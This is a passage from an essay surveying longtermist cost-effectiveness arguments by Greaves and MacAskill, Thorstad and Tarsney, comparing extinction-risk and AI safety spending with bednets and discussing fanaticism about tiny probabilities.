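| Milky Way | 10 trillion years | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10 trillion years | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The expected number of future lives depends almost entirely on the largest scenarios. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected number, whereas a 50% chance that humanity dies out soon only halves it. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate, 10¹⁸ as a low one and 10¹⁴ as a "restricted" one that excludes space settlement and digital minds. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper reaches the same 10¹⁴ from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years, with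 ten billion lives per century.

The table shows how many lives $100 spent on reducing extinction risk would save in expectation. For comparison, giving out bednets against malaria saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

| Spending | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
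| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The AI row assumes at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports figures like these. But with 10²⁴ future lives, AI safety is 4 × 10¹³ times as cost-effective as bednets. It would still be 40 million times as cost-effective if any one of the population, the probability of catastrophe or the effect of the money were divided by a million, and it would remain ahead if any one of them were too high by thirteen orders of magnitude.

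With 10¹⁴ future lives, AI safety beats bednets by a factor of 4,000, so the conclusion survives an error of only three orders of magnitude. Greaves and MacAskill describe a case with this many lives in which it fails. The chance of AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk. The risk is 100 times lower than they originally assumed, and the effect of the money is 1,000 times lower. Either change alone would leave AI safety ahead, but together they put it behind bednets by a factor of 25. Greaves and MacAskill consider this combination unreasonable but acknowledge that others disagree.

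The argument also requires giving future lives full weight. If a life counted for 1% less with each year of delay, an endless future with a constant population would be worth about as much as one century at full weight. Some people object that those who never exist lose nothing, so extinction isn't bad for them. Greaves and MacAskill think AI risk partly avoids this objection. If an AI, or a dictator with an AI, took permanent control, a vast population might still exist, and the quality of its lives would depend on what people do now.

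### When every century is equally dangerous

The calculations so far multiply a cut in risk by the number of people who could live afterwards. But surviving this century does not guarantee surviving the next one. The philosopher David Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward* how much difference this makes. Suppose each century has value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives to the end of it, so the expected value of the future is

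v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and changes nothing later. The chance of surviving this century replaces one factor of (1 − r) in every term, so the total becomes

v(1 − (1 − f)r) / r

The difference between the two is

f × v

Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life, because the risk r has two effects that cancel. When r is higher, cutting it by the fraction f prevents more catastrophes, but humanity will probably die out soon anyway.

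The result doesn't depend on how many people could live in the future. At a risk of 20% per century, the chance of lasting the billion years in Bostrom's first example is about 1 in 10⁹⁶⁹⁰⁰⁰, so the later centuries add almost nothing to the expected value. Removing a fixed amount of risk is also less valuable when the risk is high. Cutting it by 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only half a year if it is 20%.

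Thorstad's model gives 0.05 lives per $100 when applied to Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI, with ten billion lives per century and a total risk of 20%. AI safety is then only about twice as cost-effective as bednets, and the conclusion that it is better no longer survives a tenfold error in any input.

Thorstad also lets each century be more valuable than the last. If value grows in proportion to time, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v at a risk of 20% per century and 50v at 0.2%. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might when people settle space in every direction, the figures are about 60v and 75 million v. A growing population can therefore make the future enormously valuable, but it adds much less value if the risk of extinction is high every century. Assuming that action today would reduce the risk in all centuries also adds little when the risk is high. Without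 growth, a 10% cut in every century's risk is worth only about 0.56v if the risk starts at 20%.

### A period of danger that ends

Many people who worry about extinction expect the danger to pass. On this view, new technology has made the present unusually dangerous, but humanity will become much safer if it survives the next few centuries. Thorstad works out what this would do to the value of reducing risk. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries and the risk then falls to q per century for good, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

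f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − q)/q

The first part is the benefit during the dangerous period and is never more than v. The second is the benefit of reaching safety and can be very large. The table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of a 10% cut in this century's risk when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
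|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Cutting the risk is worth this much only if the danger ends soon and the risk then falls to hundreds or thousands of times below its earlier level and stays there. If the risk fell to 0.01% after two centuries but returned to 20% ten centuries later, the cut would be worth about a quarter of a century instead of 160 centuries. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, AI safety is about 3,200 times as good as bednets in the best case in the table, but only twice as good if the danger lasts 50 centuries.

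Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting such a fall and finds none of them convincing:

- Toby Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad replies that they don't explain why it would, or how wisdom would lower the risk so far. A world government, for instance, would care about more people than any national one, but several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so this would make reducing risk at most twenty times more important to it than to them.
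- Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model suggests that people will spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. But in the model consumption causes the risk, whereas most people who fear extinction blame new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend money in the best way.
- Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes. Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at one in ten thousand per century, compared with one in six for the total, so removing it would barely matter. A colony on Mars would be little protection from a hostile superintelligence.

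He leaves out a fourth reason, that AI itself might end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single agent that could manage the other risks. This is the most important omission for a reader who thinks superintelligence may arrive within decades, because no other proposed mechanism could plausibly work within a century or two and then last. But the arrival of such an AI could also be the catastrophe, so its effect on the total depends on how likely people are to control it.

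### Later risks, other risks and smaller populations

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) adds three corrections to calculations of this kind. The first concerns the period the risk covers. A cut of 10⁻⁸ can save all 10¹⁶ lives in Bostrom's example only if it is a cut in the total risk over a billion years. Humanity would then need at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving ten million centuries, which requires an average risk of no more than about two in a million per century, about 100,000 times lower than 20% per century. A cut that sounds tiny may therefore require an enormous change, most of it in centuries that people today can't control.

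The second correction is for the chance that something other than the risk being reduced will destroy humanity. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie calculated the cost per year of life saved if $250 billion cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that 10¹⁶ years of life were at stake, without allowing for other risks. The table shows Thorstad's corrections to the calculation based on one of their three estimates of biological risk.

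| Cost per year of life saved | Total risk of 20% per century | Total risk of 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | $18–50 | $18–50 |
| Allowing for other risks | $7,100–20,000 | $18–50 |
| Also cutting the risk in this century only | $35,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |

Thorstad puts the cost for the best global health charities at about $100 per year of life. The biological programme costs less than that in the original calculation, but much more after both corrections, even if the total risk is only 1%. Many governments would still pay a few thousand dollars for a year of life, so the programme could be worth funding without being the best use of the money.

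Thorstad's last correction is for population. Estimates like Bostrom's assume that there will be as many people as the Earth can support, but under standard demographic models the population has a significant chance of falling well below a billion. If the population is ten times smaller, each century is ten times less valuable, and so is each cut in risk. Digital minds might multiply much faster than people, which is one reason he thinks their population growth deserves study.

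### Uncertainty about future risk

Two replies on the EA Forum object that Thorstad's results require too much confidence. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that the value of the future stays small only if the chance of reaching a time with almost no risk is almost zero. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will always be 20% per century, and gives a 1% chance to a two-century period of danger followed by a risk of 0.01%. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, AI safety is then about 34 times as good as bednets instead of twice as good. A larger population after the danger ends would make the difference greater.

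*Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low chance of lasting a billion years. It also cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks that a common estimate of extinction risk, 0.1% a year, is at least ten times too high. At a constant 0.01% a year, or about 1% per century, AI safety would be about 40 times as good as bednets.

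These replies are right about expected value. A lower risk means a longer future, so even a small chance that the risk becomes very low can contribute most of the expected value. Thorstad's result is still a strong objection to anyone who is confident that the risk will stay high, but few people have good grounds for such confidence about the next million years. However, the replies make the case for reducing risk now depend on a possibility that may be unlikely.

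### Tarsney's model of the far future

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney calculates how low the risk has to be. He compares spending $1 million on a public health programme that gives people 10,000 extra years of healthy life with spending it on trying to reduce existential risk, such as through research on dangerous new pathogens. The calculation is not specifically about AI, but Tarsney mentions AI as one of the risks and notes that research on aligning its values might improve the lives of future people as well as make civilisation more likely to survive.

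Tarsney counts only benefits more than 1,000 years from now. If people eventually settle other stars, the expected benefit of reducing risk is

p × ∫ [vₑ + vₛ × n(t)] × e^(−rt) dt

Time t starts 1,000 years from now, and the main inputs are:

- p, the increase in the chance that civilisation survives until then. Tarsney assumes that all of humanity's work for a thousand years could raise this chance by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that work, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.
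- vₑ, the value of life on Earth, equal to 6 billion healthy years of life per year.
- vₛ, the value of life around each settled star, equal to 300 million healthy years per year.
- n(t), the number of settled stars. People spread out at a tenth of the speed of light, so this number grows with the cube of time until they have filled the Milky Way.
- r, the yearly rate of events that cancel the benefit. Civilisation might be destroyed later anyway, or another intelligent species might have replaced it if it had died out.

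In a second version, people never leave the Earth, which stays habitable for 500 million years. The table gives the value of reducing risk as a multiple of the value of the health programme.

| Yearly rate r | People settle the stars | People stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |
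| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

If people settle the stars, reducing risk is the better choice when r is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% per century. A constant risk of 20% per century is about 17 times that threshold. Over much of the range, a tenfold error in r changes the answer ten-thousandfold, because a lower rate gives people more time to spread and the number of stars they reach grows with the cube of that time. An error in p changes the answer only in proportion. The case for reducing risk survives an error of seven orders of magnitude in p if r is one in a million a year, but not an error of even one order of magnitude if r is one in ten thousand.

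If people stay on Earth, r has to be below 0.000000012 a year, which is much harder to believe. Tarsney notes that another intelligent species might evolve more often than that. But his value for p is deliberately low. If p were 10⁻¹⁰ and Earth supported a hundred times as much value as it does today, the threshold would rise to 0.006 a year. He thinks r could realistically stay below that for a civilisation that never left Earth.

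Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about which version is right. He assigns a probability of one in a thousand to space settlement and, if it happens, the same probability to a rate of one in a million or less. Those two probabilities alone make reducing risk at least 47 times as good as the health programme. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that each star could power computers running 10²⁵ happy simulated lives raises the figure to about 160 billion.

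One reviewer of the paper thought the chance of such simulated populations, or of people spreading at 80% of the speed of light, might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. At that probability, these scenarios would add practically nothing to the expected value, since none of the population estimates comes close to 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney finds the figure overconfident, because known physics seems to allow both scenarios and a future civilisation might have reasons to pursue both. He accepts that this is a matter of judgment.

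### Whether to act on tiny probabilities

In Tarsney's cautious calculation, the chance that the $1 million saves civilisation and that the future is also very large is about 2 in 10²⁰. Philosophers call it fanaticism to give up a nearly certain good for such a small chance of an enormous one. In an example from Greaves and MacAskill, you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand you could have saved will die. Many people think it is at least permissible to save the thousand.

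A reasonable rule that allows this is hard to find. Greaves and MacAskill describe an argument by Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that starts with a certain benefit and changes it in small steps. Suppose each step cuts the chance of winning to 99% of what it was and makes the prize vastly larger. Each step looks like an improvement, but after about 2,750 steps the chance is one in a trillion. Someone who accepts every step has to prefer the last gamble to the first, unless they give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. To reject the last gamble while keeping that principle, they have to say that at some step no prize is large enough to make up for a very slightly lower chance of winning. Beckstead and Thomas show that this position leads to extreme caution in other cases, and to choices that depend on distant events the chooser can't affect.

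That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to ignore small probabilities, but it doesn't make the original gamble more attractive. Greaves and MacAskill trust the theory more than the intuition, partly because psychologists have found that people handle very small probabilities badly. They still list fanaticism among the weakest points of their case, and say that research on alternatives to expected value has only just begun.

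They also argue that the probabilities are often not so small. By their estimate, spending $1 billion on AI safety has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. People wear helmets on 35-mile bike rides to reduce a 1 in 1,000,000 risk of death, and nobody considers that fanatical. One person who gives $10,000 has only a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, but 100,000 such donors together have a 1 in 100,000 chance. It would be strange to approve of their combined donation but condemn each donor for contributing to it.

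Pooling donations helps only when the probability is small because each contribution is small. It doesn't make space settlement, simulated minds or a very low future risk more likely. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate doesn't depend on space settlement or simulated minds, but it does depend on a very low future risk. At ten billion lives per century, 10¹⁴ future lives means an expected 10,000 centuries of survival. If the risk is constant, it can be no more than about 0.01% per century.

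Tarsney suggests a way to measure how far a choice depends on extreme possibilities. You remove the best and worst outcomes of each option, recalculate, and find how much probability you have to remove before the other option wins. With his cautious inputs, ignoring outcomes with a total probability of around 10⁻¹⁸ could be enough to make the health programme better. The figure might be 10⁻⁸ or more if $1 million lowered the risk by one in ten million, and if space settlement, huge populations and a very low later risk were each more likely than not. People who agree about how to treat small probabilities can still disagree about whether this choice is fanatical, because their estimates of the probabilities differ by ten orders of magnitude.
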